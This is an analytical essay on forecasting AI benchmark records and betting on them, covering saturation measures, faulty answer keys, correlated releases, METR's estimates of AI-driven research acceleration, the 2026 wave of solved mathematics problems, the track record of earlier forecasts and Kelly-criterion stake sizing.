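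Refusals can change a score by far more than any of these margins. Fable 5 declines many biology and chemistry questions for safety reasons, and evaluators can pass those questions to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8. Fable 5 scored 93.2% on GPQA Diamond with this fallback, but the score drops to 55.6% if refusals count as wrong answers, according to *Claude's Benchmark Problems*. Forecasting questions about science exams now need to specify how refusals are scored.

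### Three harder tests

Humanity's Last Exam was designed so that models would score low when it came out in January 2025. It offered a $500,000 prize pool for questions, and human reviewers looked only at those that the leading models of the time had got wrong, as Epoch AI explains. Some early progress is therefore easy, because a new model that is no better than the old ones but makes different mistakes will get some of the questions right.

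DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model released the same month, scored 8.6% on the text-only questions. By the start of April, the best score was 18.6%, according to Scale AI's *Humanity's Last Exam (Text Only)* (2025). Artificial Analysis' *Humanity's Last Exam Benchmark Leaderboard*, which uses 2,158 text-only questions, ranked Fable 5 first in August 2026 with 55.5%, followed by Claude Opus 5 with 54.9%. The best score rose 10 points in the first ten weeks and 37 points in the next 14 months. In log-odds, the two gains are much closer, at 0.89 and 1.70.

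CritPt is a test of research-level physics. More than 50 physicists wrote its problems, which were previously unpublished and resemble a graduate student's first research project. Experts spent over 40 hours on average reviewing each problem, according to Epoch AI. The answers are formulas, lists of numbers or short programs, so guessing hardly helps.

On CritPt, Gemini 3 Pro led with 9.1% in November 2025, nearly double the 4.9% of the runner-up, GPT-5.1, as The Decoder reported. By May 2026, GPT-5.5 Pro held the record at 30.6%. Artificial Analysis' *CritPt Benchmark* listed Claude Fable 5.2 as the leader in late November 2026, with 35.7%. The 5.1-point rise since May is smaller than the standard error, which is 5.7 points on a test of 70 problems.

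The CritPt record also depends on what counts as an entry. Hugging Face's *physics-intern*, a system of agents built around Gemini 3.1 Pro, scored 31.4% in May, slightly above the best score by a model on its own. The benchmark's makers have since released a revised version, and Artificial Analysis lets models run code when it tests them on that version.

Terminal-Bench-Science is a set of 70 research tasks from the life, physical, earth and mathematical sciences and engineering. A model has to plan an investigation, carry it out on a computer and check the result. Fable 5 scored 24.7% and Opus 5 scored 29.0%. Fable 5.1 then scored 52.6%, according to figures from Anthropic that Vellum reproduces, and GPT-6 Astra reached 64.6% within weeks. The jump from Opus 5 to Fable 5.1 was 23.6 points, or 1.00 in log-odds, the largest single gain in any of these histories. Each model's score has a standard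 error of about 4 points, so a gain this large is very unlikely to be luck.

| | GPQA Diamond | Humanity's Last Exam, text only | CritPt | Terminal-Bench-Science |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First and latest score | 42% to 96.3% | 8.6% to 55.5% | 9.1% to 35.7% | 24.7% to 64.6% |
| Period | 34 months | 17 months | 12 months | 3 months |
| Total log-odds gain | 3.5 | 2.6 | 1.7 | 1.7 |
| New records | 12 (about 4 a year) | at least 2 | at least 2 | 3 |
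| Launch to saturation | about 2 years | not saturated | not saturated | not saturated |

For Humanity's Last Exam and CritPt, the table uses the leader on a few dates. These data are enough to calculate the cumulative gain, but they provide only a minimum for the number of records and little information about single jumps.

### Why the largest jumps in points come in the middle

The same log-odds gain adds more percentage points to a score near 50% than to one near 0% or 100%. A gain of 0.2 adds 5 points to a score of 50% but only about 1 to a score of 5% or 95%.

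The histories fit this pattern. The largest jump on Terminal-Bench-Science ended at 52.6%. The largest on GPQA Diamond was o1's 15 points, from 62% to 77%. GPQA Diamond has four options per question, so guessing gets 25% and the middle of the usable range is about 62% rather than 50%. Gemini 3.1 Pro gained only 3.8 points, but its gain in log-odds was close to o1's, at 0.65 compared with 0.72.

o1's gain was also the largest on GPQA Diamond when measured in log-odds, so the score's position on the scale doesn't fully explain it. The gain came from a change in method, with OpenAI training the model to reason at length before answering.

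A typical GPQA Diamond gain of 0.23 in log-odds would raise the current text-only record on Humanity's Last Exam from 55.5% to about 61%, but it would raise the current GPQA Diamond record only from 96.3% to 97.0%.

### What makes a benchmark saturate

Akhtar and colleagues compared 60 text-only benchmarks for language models. They drew candidates from widely cited papers and from 61 reports that leading developers published with their models between 2022 and 2025. Twenty-three researchers then recorded the properties of each benchmark, such as its age, how many questions it had and whether they were public.

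To measure saturation, they compare the best score, s₁, with the fifth best, s₅:

S = exp(−R²), where R = (s₁ − s₅)/SE

SE is the standard error of the difference between the two scores. S is near 1 when the top five are close together relative to the noise. Akhtar and colleagues call a benchmark highly saturated when S is at least 0.7, and 29 of the 60 met that threshold.

Age and test size were the most consistent predictors of saturation. Larger tests were less saturated. Among benchmarks less than two years old, 43% were highly saturated, compared with 55% of those more than five years old, a modest difference that wasn't statistically significant on its own.

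Several features meant to keep benchmarks from saturating made no clear difference. Benchmarks with private questions were about as saturated as public ones, although only four of the 60 were private, too few to rule out a moderate benefit. Benchmarks with open-ended questions did no better than multiple-choice ones. Those in several languages appeared to last longer, but mostly because they were newer. After the researchers allowed for age, how often a benchmark was cited made no clear difference either. Benchmarks written by experts did seem to last longer than others of similar age.

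The test-size result is partly built into the index, because more questions mean a smaller SE and a lower S. The researchers also calculated SE using the square root of the number of questions, to stop a few huge tests from dominating. This treats a 198-question exam as if it had 14 questions. When they used the full number instead, the order of the benchmarks barely changed, but only 18% stayed in the same saturation category out of five. The figure of 29 out of 60 is therefore much less reliable than the ranking.

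A high S is also weak evidence that records are about to stop. In June 2024 the top five scores on GPQA Diamond in Epoch AI's data ran from 46% to 54%. That gives an S of 0.83, well into the "highly saturated" range, but the record has since risen by 42 points. With the full 198 questions, S would have been 0.08. Akhtar and colleagues distinguish saturation from stagnation, in which the top models are close together but far from the maximum. The index can't separate the two, so a forecaster also has to look at how high the scores are.

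### Ceilings set by wrong answers

Some exam questions have a wrong answer in the key, or no right answer at all. Suppose this is true of a share w of the questions. If a model gets a share a of the valid questions right and matches the key on a share g of the faulty ones, its score is

(1 − w)a + wg

LabIndex reports an estimate by Epoch AI that about 8% of GPQA Diamond questions may be invalid. If so, a model that answered every valid question correctly would score 92% if it never matched the answer key on the invalid ones, and 94% if it matched the key on a quarter of them, as expected from random guessing.

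GPT-6 Astra's 96.3% is higher than both. If 8% of questions are faulty, a model that answered all the others correctly would still have to match the answer key on more than half of the faulty ones to score that high. Fewer questions may be faulty than Epoch AI thought. Models may also be good at guessing what a question's author meant, since many errors are ordinary misconceptions or slips. Or they may have seen the answers in training.

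Forecasters can't always tell which questions have wrong answer keys, but they can count the questions a model still misses. A score of 96.3% leaves about seven. To reach 98%, a model must match the key on three or four of those, which means giving a wrong answer wherever the key is wrong. The chance is therefore lower than a log-odds calculation with a ceiling of 100% gives. If there is a good estimate c of the true ceiling, replacing ln(p/(1−p)) with ln(p/(c−p)) corrects for this.

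The ceiling may be lower on parts of Humanity's Last Exam. Specialists who checked its text-only chemistry and biology questions found that published research directly contradicted about 29% of the answers. Artificial Analysis now lists HLE-Diamond, a refined set of 1,000 questions, as a separate benchmark.

Correcting a benchmark's answer key can raise the record score without any new model. In June 2026 Epoch AI corrected 135 FrontierMath problems and removed 12 of the original 350, according to Digital Applied (2026). If errors in the old answers had limited scores, the corrections account for part of any rise between the two versions.

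### Counting releases instead of records

Records on the five tests in Epoch AI's data cluster strongly in time. Besides GPQA Diamond and FrontierMath, the tests cover programming, common sense and simple visual physics. Between September 2024 and September 2025, models set 29 new records on only 15 dates, counting each record from the model's release and leaving out one undated entry. Four of the five records were broken on 12 September 2024, when OpenAI released o1-preview and o1-mini, and four were broken on 16 April 2025, when it released o3 and o4-mini.

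The sizes of the gains are related too. When o1 came out in December 2024, it gained 0.72 in log-odds on GPQA Diamond, 0.41 on the programming test and about 1.6 on FrontierMath, where the record rose from 2% to 9%. A forecaster who counts these as three large jumps gives triple weight to one advance in training. Averaging the gains within a release and counting the result as one case avoids this.

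If records come in equal groups of m, and the correlation within a group is ρ, then n records are worth about

n/(1 + (m − 1)ρ)

independent cases. With a correlation of 0.5, the five records that Fable 5 set on one day are worth 5/(1 + 4 × 0.5), or 1.7 cases. With a correlation of 1 they are worth one. The true correlation is hard to estimate, so counting each release once is a sensible default. For the five tests, that means 15 cases instead of 29.

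This doesn't change the average rate of about five records a year per test, but it makes the rate less certain. The standard error is about 19% of the rate with 29 independent events and 26% with 15.

When a question covers several exams, the odds depend on whether new records tend to occur together, as with the categories at CASP. Suppose each of five exams has a 50% chance of a new record this quarter. If the exams are independent, the chance of at least one record is 97% and the chance of all five is 3%. If one release sets records on either all five or none, both chances are 50%. The actual chances are somewhere in between, because most releases set records on only some exams.

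A forecaster can first estimate the number of record-setting releases, then the chance that each one breaks the record on the exam in question. In Epoch AI's data, the GPQA Diamond record fell on 6 of the 15 dates, or 40%. At that rate, three more such releases would have had a 1 − 0.6³, or 78%, chance of bringing at least one new record. The 40% rate would be too high for GPQA Diamond today, because only about seven questions are left to gain, but it is a reasonable starting point for an exam whose record is still in the middle of the score range.

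## Correcting the base rate for present conditions

Using a base rate means assuming that next year will resemble the years the rate came from. When conditions have changed, it is better to correct the expected number of records or the size of the gains than to adjust the final probability by feel. For example, the 7% chance that a benchmark's error rate falls from 20% to 10% within a year was calculated from an expected two records with gains of the usual size.

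### Conditions that change the rate

Large gains become less likely as a score nears its limit. Log-odds already allow for a ceiling of 100%, so a forecaster who uses them only needs to make a correction if the ceiling is lower. Suppose 5% of the questions have wrong answers in the key and the ceiling is 95%. Going from 80% to 90% then takes a log-odds gain of 1.22 instead of 0.81, and the chance that a single new record's gain is that large falls from 2.7% to 1.1%.

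Progress can also slow long before it reaches the limit. METR's *Q: How much has discovery accelerated?* (2026) includes the history of the matrix-multiplication exponent, which describes how fast the work of multiplying two tables of numbers grows with their size. The exponent can't go below 2. Mathematicians lowered the best proven value from 2.81 to 2.38 between 1969 and 1990, but their six improvements since 2010 total only 0.0024.

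More teams make more attempts, which raises the number of records. In the earlier example from Yin and Wang's model, where ten more attempts had a 55% chance of producing a record, twenty would have a 72% chance. Doubling the attempts therefore raises the chance by about a third, provided the new teams are as good as the old ones.

The effect of money is harder to isolate. Developers of OpenSSL, a widely used encryption library, disclosed 6 security flaws in 2025 and 39 by early August 2026, and AI systems found at least 18 of the 39. METR lists heavy spending on using AI to search for flaws as one possible reason for the rise. But people have also spent heavily on AI for the nanoGPT speedrun, a contest to train a small language model as fast as possible. The five improvements credited to AI there make up a fairly small share of the progress.

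New data mainly affect the size of gains. On Matbench Discovery, switching from the standard training data to the larger set brought a log-odds gain roughly eight to eleven times the median gain of the last three records. This is a reason to allow for a large jump only if someone has already announced a much bigger dataset and the rules permit its use. At CASP, however, new data contributed little to the jumps in single-protein prediction.

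Scheduled contests and model releases mostly affect when records are broken. The chance of a new CASP record is close to zero in a year without results, even if the long-run average rate of new records is high. For language models, the forecaster can count the major releases expected before the deadline and lower the estimate if there are none.

The date and the size of a jump can have different causes, as they did for the first non-stop flight across the Atlantic. The *Daily Mail* had offered a large cash prize, and several crews prepared to compete for it after the First World War. Alcock and Brown won in 1919, crossing about four times as fast as the best passenger liner. Grace (2020), in *Discontinuous progress in history*, attributes the size of the jump to the planes' range. Planes had been getting faster for years, but their speed didn't count towards this record until they could fly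 the whole distance. Similarly, an AI company may have an unreleased model well ahead of the public record, so that months of progress appear as one jump when the model is released.

### AI doing part of the research

AI systems now do some of the work of improving AI. METR measures this ability with a model's "time horizon", the task length at which the model succeeds half the time. *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that METR estimates how long a human expert would need for each of a set of tasks, then fits a curve to the model's successes and failures. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, report that horizons on METR's largely software tasks are doubling about every 3.6 months, or growing roughly tenfold a year. Earlier in the year, *METR time horizons now 10x year* described a similar pace and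 predicted a return to a slower one in 2026 or 2027, but there was no sign of a slowdown by November.

A tenfold longer horizon doesn't mean ten times as many records. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), which used Anthropic's internal data, provides more direct evidence. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that METR found capabilities advancing about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025 (interval roughly 1.3 to 3 times) and attributed most of the speed-up to AI. The forecaster Ryan Greenblatt had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times this year. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, so outsiders can't check how METR reached its estimate.

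A factor of two is therefore a reasonable correction for a language-model exam whose history ends in 2025. In the worked example, the chance of a single jump from 80% to 90% was about 5%, and doubling the number of records would raise it to about 10%. A history made up mostly of 2026 records already includes much of the speed-up, so applying the factor to it would count that part twice.

Specialised benchmarks have shown much less acceleration. In August 2026 METR examined seven series of optimisation records, including chess-engine strength, file compression and the time needed to train an image classifier, and found no clear acceleration in any of them. An AI system had set the latest confirmed record for training the classifier, cutting the time by about 23%, but that was not an outstanding gain by the contest's standards. AI agents collected the data, and METR warns that it probably still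 contains mistakes. Records on Matbench Discovery have not clearly sped up either, with two F1 records so far in 2026 against an average of 1.9 a year. Until records on a benchmark like this start to come faster, it makes sense not to adjust its arrival rate.

### Abrupt progress in other technologies

A forecaster may also want to allow for a breakthrough that nobody can identify yet. AI Impacts looked for sudden jumps in 38 technological trends, measuring each jump in years of progress at the earlier rate. Twenty of the trends had at least one jump of ten years or more, and fifteen had at least one of a hundred years or more.

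Many of those trends were noisy or had very few data points, so a departure from them meant little. The researchers therefore judged which jumps clearly broke with the earlier trend and called them robust. Only ten events produced jumps that were both large and robust:

| Event | Year | Record it raised |
|---|---|---|
| Pyramid of Djoser | about 2650 BC | Height of structures |
| SS *Great Eastern* | 1858 | Size of ships |
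| First transatlantic telegraph | 1858 | Speed of short messages across the Atlantic |
| Second transatlantic telegraph | 1866 | Speed of short messages across the Atlantic |
| Paris Gun | 1918 | Altitude of a man-made object |
| First non-stop transatlantic flight | 1919 | Speed of crossing the Atlantic |
| George Washington Bridge | 1931 | Length of a bridge span |
| Nuclear weapons | 1945 | Power of explosives by weight |
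| First intercontinental missile | 1957 | Speed of carrying a weapon across the Atlantic |
| The ceramic YBa₂Cu₃O₇ | 1987 | Temperature of superconduction |

Even this list depends on the assumed trend. Grace puts the *Great Eastern* about 400 years ahead of trend, but only 11 or 13 years ahead if the trend is the hyperbolic curve that fits British warships.

The ten events affected 12 of the 38 trends, or 32%. This rate is too high for technology in general, because the researchers started from cases that they or others already suspected were abrupt. AI Impacts treats the figure as a loose upper bound.

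Nuño Sempere, a forecaster, tried to avoid this selection by taking 50 technologies from a Wikipedia list that its editors had compiled for other reasons, which gives a sample much closer to a random one. From quick reading, Sempere judged that 12 of them had gone through a big discontinuity, and guessed that about a third of those would pass AI Impacts' stricter test, leaving about 4 in 50, or 8%. For a technology that does have such a discontinuity, Sempere put the chance of it happening at about 1% a year, or roughly 0.1% a year for a technology picked at random.

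Neither estimate adds much to a one-year forecast for a single benchmark. AI Impacts found that 1.4% of new data points were large, robust jumps. At two records a year, the chance of such a jump would be about 3% a year, and even this is too high because of how the trends were selected. Sempere's estimate is far lower. A benchmark is also much narrower than most of the technologies on the list, such as aviation, which had many chances to produce a break.

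The jumps in these studies are also much larger than those in most bets. If a record has been rising by five points a year, going from 80% to 90% is a two-year jump, while a ten-year jump would be 50 points. Even AlexNet, the neural network that transformed image recognition in 2012, didn't produce a ten-year jump in the error rate on its benchmark, measured against the previous two years of results. No chess program produced a ten-year jump in performance between 1984 and 2018 either.

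These frequencies come from centuries in which people did the research. Sempere noted that they might not apply once AI does it.

### When the base rate breaks: mathematics in 2026

djbinder (2026), in *Quantifying the mathocalypse*, ranked open mathematics problems by how often papers mention them and counted how many of the top 100 had fallen. AI systems and mathematicians resolved 32 in six months, more than in the whole period from 1992 to 2025. The previous record for a single year was four. The Riemann hypothesis, perhaps the most famous of them all, fell on 20 November to Levent Alpöge of Anthropic, working with internal Claude models.

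No reasonable estimate from the old record would have allowed for 32 solutions in six months. Fewer than 32 solutions in 34 years is less than one a year, so the new pace was at least about 70 times the old average. Even if the old rate had been four a year, the constant-rate formula would put the chance of that many or more in six months below one in 10²⁶. Allowing for the way records bunch would make the chance much higher, but still negligible.

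Other tests of mathematical ability had shown warning signs. In July 2025 several AI models solved five of the six problems at the International Mathematical Olympiad. Quanta Magazine calls this the tipping point in *The AI Revolution in Math Has Arrived* (2026), although Olympiad problems have known answers. When Epoch AI launched a benchmark of unsolved problems, it judged in *FrontierMath: Open Problems* that AI would probably soon solve problems no human had. In June 2026 four AI systems together passed seven of ten research problems that mathematicians had set for them, as Johnson reported in *For centuries, math has been a human endeavor*.

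The lists of open problems gave much weaker evidence. Mathematicians had been solving just under two problems a year from Ben Green's list of 100. By August 2026, AI had helped to solve three problems across five well-known lists, including Green's. METR called this weak evidence of acceleration. There were more data on Paul Erdős's problems, but no reliable baseline. Quanta Magazine (2026) reports that 111 of these problems changed from "open" to "solved" between January 2024 and August 2025, but mathematicians had solved some of them years earlier.

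A forecaster could have learned more by estimating the number of attempts and the success rate separately. In August a writer at the newsletter Understanding AI guessed that AI succeeded on at most 1 to 5% of the conjectures it tried. Willison (2026) noted that OpenAI had just solved ten hard problems for less than $2,000 each, but hadn't said how many attempts failed. If failures cost no more than successes, OpenAI could try 4,000 problems for under $8 million. Even at a success rate of 1 to 5%, it would solve 40 to 200 of them.

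In October OpenAI released papers on 372 of the roughly 4,000 problems it had given a model. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) reports that 63% of the 372 were full solutions, or about 6% of the problems tried, at a very rough cost of $100 to $1,000 per result. The success rate was only slightly above the August guess. There were so many solutions because a company could now afford thousands of attempts at once.

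So the break was hard to foresee in 2025 but much less so by August 2026, when a careful forecaster might have put the chance of a flood of solutions at one in three or higher. But similar signs have not always been followed by faster progress. In January 2026 a group of researchers reported that a simple AI system had advanced the frontier on all five optimisation problems they attempted, at trivial cost. METR would have expected a significant acceleration to follow, and is somewhat puzzled that there is none in the public record.

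### Should laboratory sciences behave alike?

A computer can check a mathematical proof, and finding one requires no experiments, whereas most sciences lack both advantages. Reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding success, has driven gains in mathematics and coding because success in both is easy to check. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) explains that the method is harder to use where success is ill-defined or slow to confirm. When METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, its staff judged none of the designs useful.

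Many science benchmarks nevertheless take few resources to score, even in sciences that depend on the laboratory. An AI agent could train many small crystal models and check each against known answers without making a single crystal. Improving predictions of how drugs bind would be much harder if they are limited by a shortage of measured structures, because someone would have to produce and measure new ones. Whether a better score needs new experiments therefore matters more to a forecaster than whether the subject is a laboratory science.

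Easy scoring alone doesn't make records fall faster, since the optimisation records that failed to accelerate are also easy to check. Mathematics had a large backlog of separate problems that AI could work through in parallel. A benchmark has a single record that teams have been trying to beat for years, and each gain leaves less room for the next. Rapid progress like that in mathematics is therefore more likely across a list of unsolved scientific problems than on a single benchmark.

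### Mixing a slow and a fast regime

If the old rate may have broken, a forecaster can estimate the chance of the event twice, once assuming that the old conditions continue and once assuming that progress has become much faster. The combined chance is

P = (1 − w) × P_slow + w × P_fast

where w is the probability of the fast regime. For the bet on 80% rising to 90%, the slow estimate is the 7% from past records. The same model gives about 24% if the two expected gains are each twice as large, and about 30% if records also come slightly more often. With an 80% weight on the slow regime and 20% on the fast one, the result is

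0.8 × 7% + 0.2 × 30% = 11.6%, or about 12%

More than half of that comes from the fast regime, which the forecaster considers unlikely. A weight of 10% on the fast regime would give 9%, and a weight of 40% would give 16%. Choosing the weight takes judgement, but evidence can guide it. For a specialised benchmark whose records still come at the old pace, 10 or 20% seems enough. A higher weight makes sense if AI agents can already run the whole cycle of proposing, training and scoring a new system, and if recent gains on similar tests have been unusual.

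Forecasters should correct both estimates for known conditions before mixing them. A true ceiling of 95%, for example, lowers the chance of a new record in the fast regime as well as the slow one. A forecaster who has already built a speed-up into the slow estimate should not also raise w because of it.

New results then change the probability of the fast regime through Bayes' rule. If the record reaches 90% within the year, that probability rises from 20% to 0.06/0.116, or 52%. If it doesn't, the probability falls only to 16%, because even in the fast regime the record had a 70% chance of falling short.

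## From a probability to a bet

Before betting on an estimate, a forecaster should check whether earlier forecasts of benchmark scores were too low or too high. Those forecasts were mostly too low on tests where progress continued and often too high on tests where it had stopped.

### How earlier forecasts turned out

In 2019 Open Philanthropy, a grant-making foundation, commissioned a set of forecasts on AI progress from Metaculus. Prieto (2023), in *Takeaways from the Metaculus AI Progress Tournament*, scored the forecasts for the 69 of 111 questions that had resolved by June 2023. The forecasts were too low for benchmark scores and too high for computing power and the number of papers published. They were also not very accurate, averaging 0.701 on Metaculus's logarithmic scale, compared with 2.17 for all numeric questions on the site. A forecast that spreads probability evenly over the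 allowed range scores 0 on this scale.

The questions about COCO, the object-detection benchmark, show one cause. In early 2021, forecasters predicting the record four months ahead gave a median near 57.4 and put half of their probability between 57.3 and 57.6, which left almost no room for a new record. A new paper then raised the record to 58.7. On the two-year version, Metaculus' *What will the state-of-the-art object detection performance on COCO be* (2021), they expected progress, but their median of 62.8 was still below the result of 65.4.

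Of the 32 benchmark questions that had resolved, 15 came out above the forecast's upper quartile, compared with the eight or so expected if the forecasts had been well calibrated. Some of the largest overestimates, however, were on tests whose records had stopped improving. Nobody improved the record on SQuAD 2.0, a reading test, between June 2021 and February 2023, although forecasters had expected a gain of about a point. The record on WikiSQL, a test of turning questions into database queries, stayed at 87.8, although they had expected 91.6.

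The best-known underestimate concerns MATH, a set of competition mathematics problems. In *AI forecasting one year in*, Steinhardt (2022) describes a contest in which paid forecasters on the platform Hypermind expected the record to rise from 6.9% to 12.7% by 30 June 2022. It reached 50.3%, a log-odds gain of 2.61 rather than the expected 0.67. But that result came out on the day the question closed. Had the question closed a day earlier, the record would still have been about 7%, and the same forecast would have looked too optimistic. The forecasters also underestimated progress on MMLU, a broad academic exam, where they predicted 57.1% and the result was about 68%. Progress on a test of how well image classifiers resist deliberately altered pictures was somewhat slower than they forecast.

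Some forecasters did much better the following year. *AI forecasting two years in* (Steinhardt, 2023) reports that the results for MATH and MMLU fell at the 41st and 66th percentiles of Steinhardt's own forecasts, and that Metaculus did about as well. The Hypermind forecasters were again far too low on MMLU. At one point their median was 72.5%, even though Steinhardt estimated that simply combining two published methods would give 74.2%. A Metaculus crowd came very close on another MMLU question, *What will be state-of-the-art accuracy on the Massive Multitask dataset*, with a median of 86.6% against a result of 86.4%.

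In a 2022 tournament on threats to humanity, a larger group of 169 superforecasters and subject experts made forecasts. Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* covers three benchmark results and AI's gold-level performance at the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad. On average, superforecasters had given these outcomes a probability of 9.7%, and experts 24.6%. For the Olympiad result alone, the figures were 2.3% and 8.6%. The same people overestimated progress in climate technology, so they were not pessimistic about all technical progress. Individual forecasters were also no more accurate than an algorithm that extended the current trend, which is a good reason to start a forecast from the history of records.

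The 2025 survey of 421 people, whose starting scores caused so much trouble, had better results. Epoch AI compares its median forecasts with the scores at the end of the year:

| Benchmark | Median forecast | Result | Forecast minus result, in log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench | 1.1 | 1.13 | – |
| FrontierMath | 40% | 40.7% | −0.03 |
| SWE-bench Verified | 88% | 80.9% | +0.55 |
| OSWorld | 60% | 72.6% | −0.57 |
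| Cybench | 62% | 82% | −1.03 |

Some respondents expected laboratories to withhold high Cybench scores, because the scores would suggest that their models were good at hacking. Some reasoned that the 72% record on SWE-bench Verified would rise quickly towards saturation. These respondents may not be typical, since half of them expected machines to outperform people at every task by 2030.

Even people who expect fast progress have had to raise their forecasts in 2026. Planned Obsolescence's *Hurtling through 2026* (2026) says a January forecast of METR's time horizon for the whole year already looked too low by early March.

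This doesn't mean that a forecaster should usually bet on Yes, because question-writers often choose ambitious thresholds. The Metaculus question *Will an AI achieve >85% performance on the FrontierMath benchmark before 2026?* attracted 293 forecasters and resolved No. In a broader Metaculus tournament in spring 2026, 67% of yes/no questions resolved No, according to *FutureEval spring results*.

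Raising the forecast score a little therefore makes sense on an active benchmark with a record in the middle of the range, unless the estimate already corrects for faster progress. If few teams still submit results, "no change" should get more weight.

### Language models as forecasters

A forecaster could also ask a language model for the probability. *Scientific reasoning does not reliably translate into scientific forecasting in frontier AI* (Wu, Lu and colleagues, 2026) tested six models on CUSP, a set of questions about 4,760 scientific events from January 2024 to March 2026, including new records on benchmarks such as GPQA Diamond. The main results cover events that happened after each model's training data ended.

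The models were good at picking which method would lead to an advance. The best, GPT-5.4, chose correctly from four options 79% of the time. But the models were close to chance at predicting whether an advance would occur at all. None got more than 52.6% of those questions right, while always answering "No" would have scored 57%. All six were also overconfident on these questions. Letting the models search older material helped but left a large gap.

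They also tended to predict dates that were too late, with a median error between four months and just over two years. In one example, the models were told that the record on OSWorld-Verified, a revised version of the computer-use test, was 79.6% in April 2026. The record reached 83% the next month, but all of the models predicted a later date.

The models would probably do better on a bet about a record than they did on CUSP. Many of CUSP's false statements are real findings with a detail changed, so the yes/no questions partly test whether a model can guess the details. Every event in CUSP had also happened by March 2026, so a model's predicted date could be years too late but only months too early. That would make predictions late on average even without a real bias. The OSWorld example doesn't have this problem, but it is only one case.

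Wu and colleagues also gave people and GPT-4o the same evidence about 100 AI-related events. People got 73% of the yes/no questions right, compared with 52.5% for GPT-4o. However, many of the events had already happened when people answered, so they may have remembered some outcomes despite instructions to skip any they recognised. GPT-4o was also an old model by then.

AI systems do much better in live tournaments on general questions. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) compares ten professional forecasters with a team of the ten best AI systems. The score is 100 times the natural logarithm of the ratio between the probabilities that the two teams gave to the actual outcome. The AI team was 20 points behind in the second quarter of 2025, 1.25 behind in spring 2026 and 0.26 behind in the summer. The summer gap could easily be luck. The Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models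 have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reached a similar conclusion in July, although its human forecasts date from 2024. *The AI Forecasting Agenda* (Alexander, 2026) puts general models like ChatGPT and Claude about six months behind the specialised systems.

Good Judgment, a company that sells human forecasts, disputes the claim of parity. Its *Not So Fast* argues that an AI system anchored to market prices will follow the market even when it overreacts. A bettor therefore can't use a model that has seen the price as an independent check on it.

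The tournament results and CUSP are compatible. The tournament systems use newer models, search the news and combine several forecasts. Most of the tournament questions are about subjects such as politics and the economy. The systems' success is a reason to consult a good one, but it is weaker evidence that such a system can forecast benchmark records.

*AI forecasting in 2026* (2026), a summary of Metaculus's own studies, reports that among prize-winning systems in one tournament, 40% of the top 15 calculated base rates explicitly, compared with 7% of the bottom half. Systems that combined several forecasts or capped extreme probabilities also tended to do better. These are correlations from a survey of 39 developers, so they don't prove that the techniques improved the results. Combining more forecasts doesn't always help. Wilson found that a team of all 274 systems did far worse than the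 best ten.

A sensible approach is to give a current model the dated record history and the exact rules, ask it to calculate the base rate first, take the median of several runs, and only then show it the market price. One developer has its system review any large disagreement with the market at that stage. The Forecasting Research Institute's *LLMs Are Closing the Gap on Human Superforecasters* reports that this review improved the system's Brier score, the average squared error of its probabilities, by nearly 0.01. That is about half the gap between superforecasters and the best general models in late 2025.

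Language models may be more useful for predicting which system will lead. *How Much Do Language Models Already Know About AI Systems* (2026) found that they correctly ordered 77 to 80% of pairs of AI systems on a benchmark. Testing a model on past questions is risky because its training data may include the answers, and telling it to ignore them does not solve the problem.

### Comparing the estimate with the price

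Suppose a market asks whether the record on a benchmark will rise from 80% to 90% within a year. A Yes contract costs 0.15 and a No contract costs 0.85, and each pays 1 if it is right. Based on past records, the chance of Yes is 7%, or 11.6% after allowing for a faster pace of progress. Both are below the 15% implied by the Yes price, so the forecaster should consider buying No.

*Application of the Kelly Criterion to Prediction Markets* (Meister, 2024) points out that a market price is not exactly a probability. *Learning Performance of Prediction Markets with Kelly Bettors* (Beygelzimer, Langford and Pennock, 2012) shows that if all traders follow a standard rule for sizing bets, the price equals the average of their beliefs, weighted by their wealth. One rich trader can therefore move the price a long way.

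But that trader may have information that others lack. A participant in two of the contests with MMLU questions had learned GPT-4's result months before the public, and decided not to forecast it. Others might trade on such knowledge. A recent announcement or a different reading of the rules could also explain a price, and is worth looking for before betting against it.

The estimate also has to allow for a wrong or surprising resolution. In August 2023, after the deadline for Steinhardt's forecasts, a paper reported 84.3% on MATH for a version of GPT-4 that could run code. Commenters disagreed about whether it would count on Metaculus, because the question's text didn't clearly exclude such tools. If p is the chance that No is correct and e is the chance that the judges resolve the question the wrong way, the chance of winning is

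p(1 − e) + (1 − p)e

With p at 93% and e at 2%, this is 91.3%. An annulled question is less harmful if the market refunds the stake. Metaculus annulled 30 of 327 questions, or 9%, in the spring tournament. If annulment is equally likely whichever side is right, it lowers the bet's average profit but doesn't change the best stake.

Money in a bet also can't earn anything elsewhere. If the bettor could earn 4% a year, paying 0.85 now is like paying 0.85 × 1.04, or 0.884, when the market resolves in a year. With an 11.6% chance of Yes, a No contract is worth 0.884 on average, so the bet no longer has any advantage. The wait can also continue after a question closes. Metaculus' *What will be state-of-the-art performance on the MATH dataset* (2022) closed on 29 June 2025 but was scheduled to resolve two months later.

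### How much to stake

The standard rule for sizing a bet is the Kelly criterion. It picks the stake that makes a bettor's money grow fastest over a long series of bets, which is the same as maximising the expected logarithm of wealth. If p is the chance of winning and q is the price, a stake of a share f of the bankroll gives an expected log growth of

p ln(1 + f(1 − q)/q) + (1 − p) ln(1 − f)

The first term is for a win and the second for a loss. The expression is largest when

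f = (p − q)/(1 − q)

If Yes has a 7% chance, No has a 93% chance, and the stake is (0.93 − 0.85)/(1 − 0.85), or 53% of the bankroll. If Yes has an 11.6% chance, the stake is about 23%. The stake more than halves because the gap between No's probability and its price falls from 8 points to 3.4.

Small corrections for resolution and lost interest have a similar effect:

| | Stake if Yes has a 7% chance | Stake if Yes has an 11.6% chance |
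|---|---|---|
| No corrections | 53% | 23% |
| 2% chance of a wrong resolution | 42% | 12% |
| 4% interest lost | 40% | none |
| Both | 25% | none |

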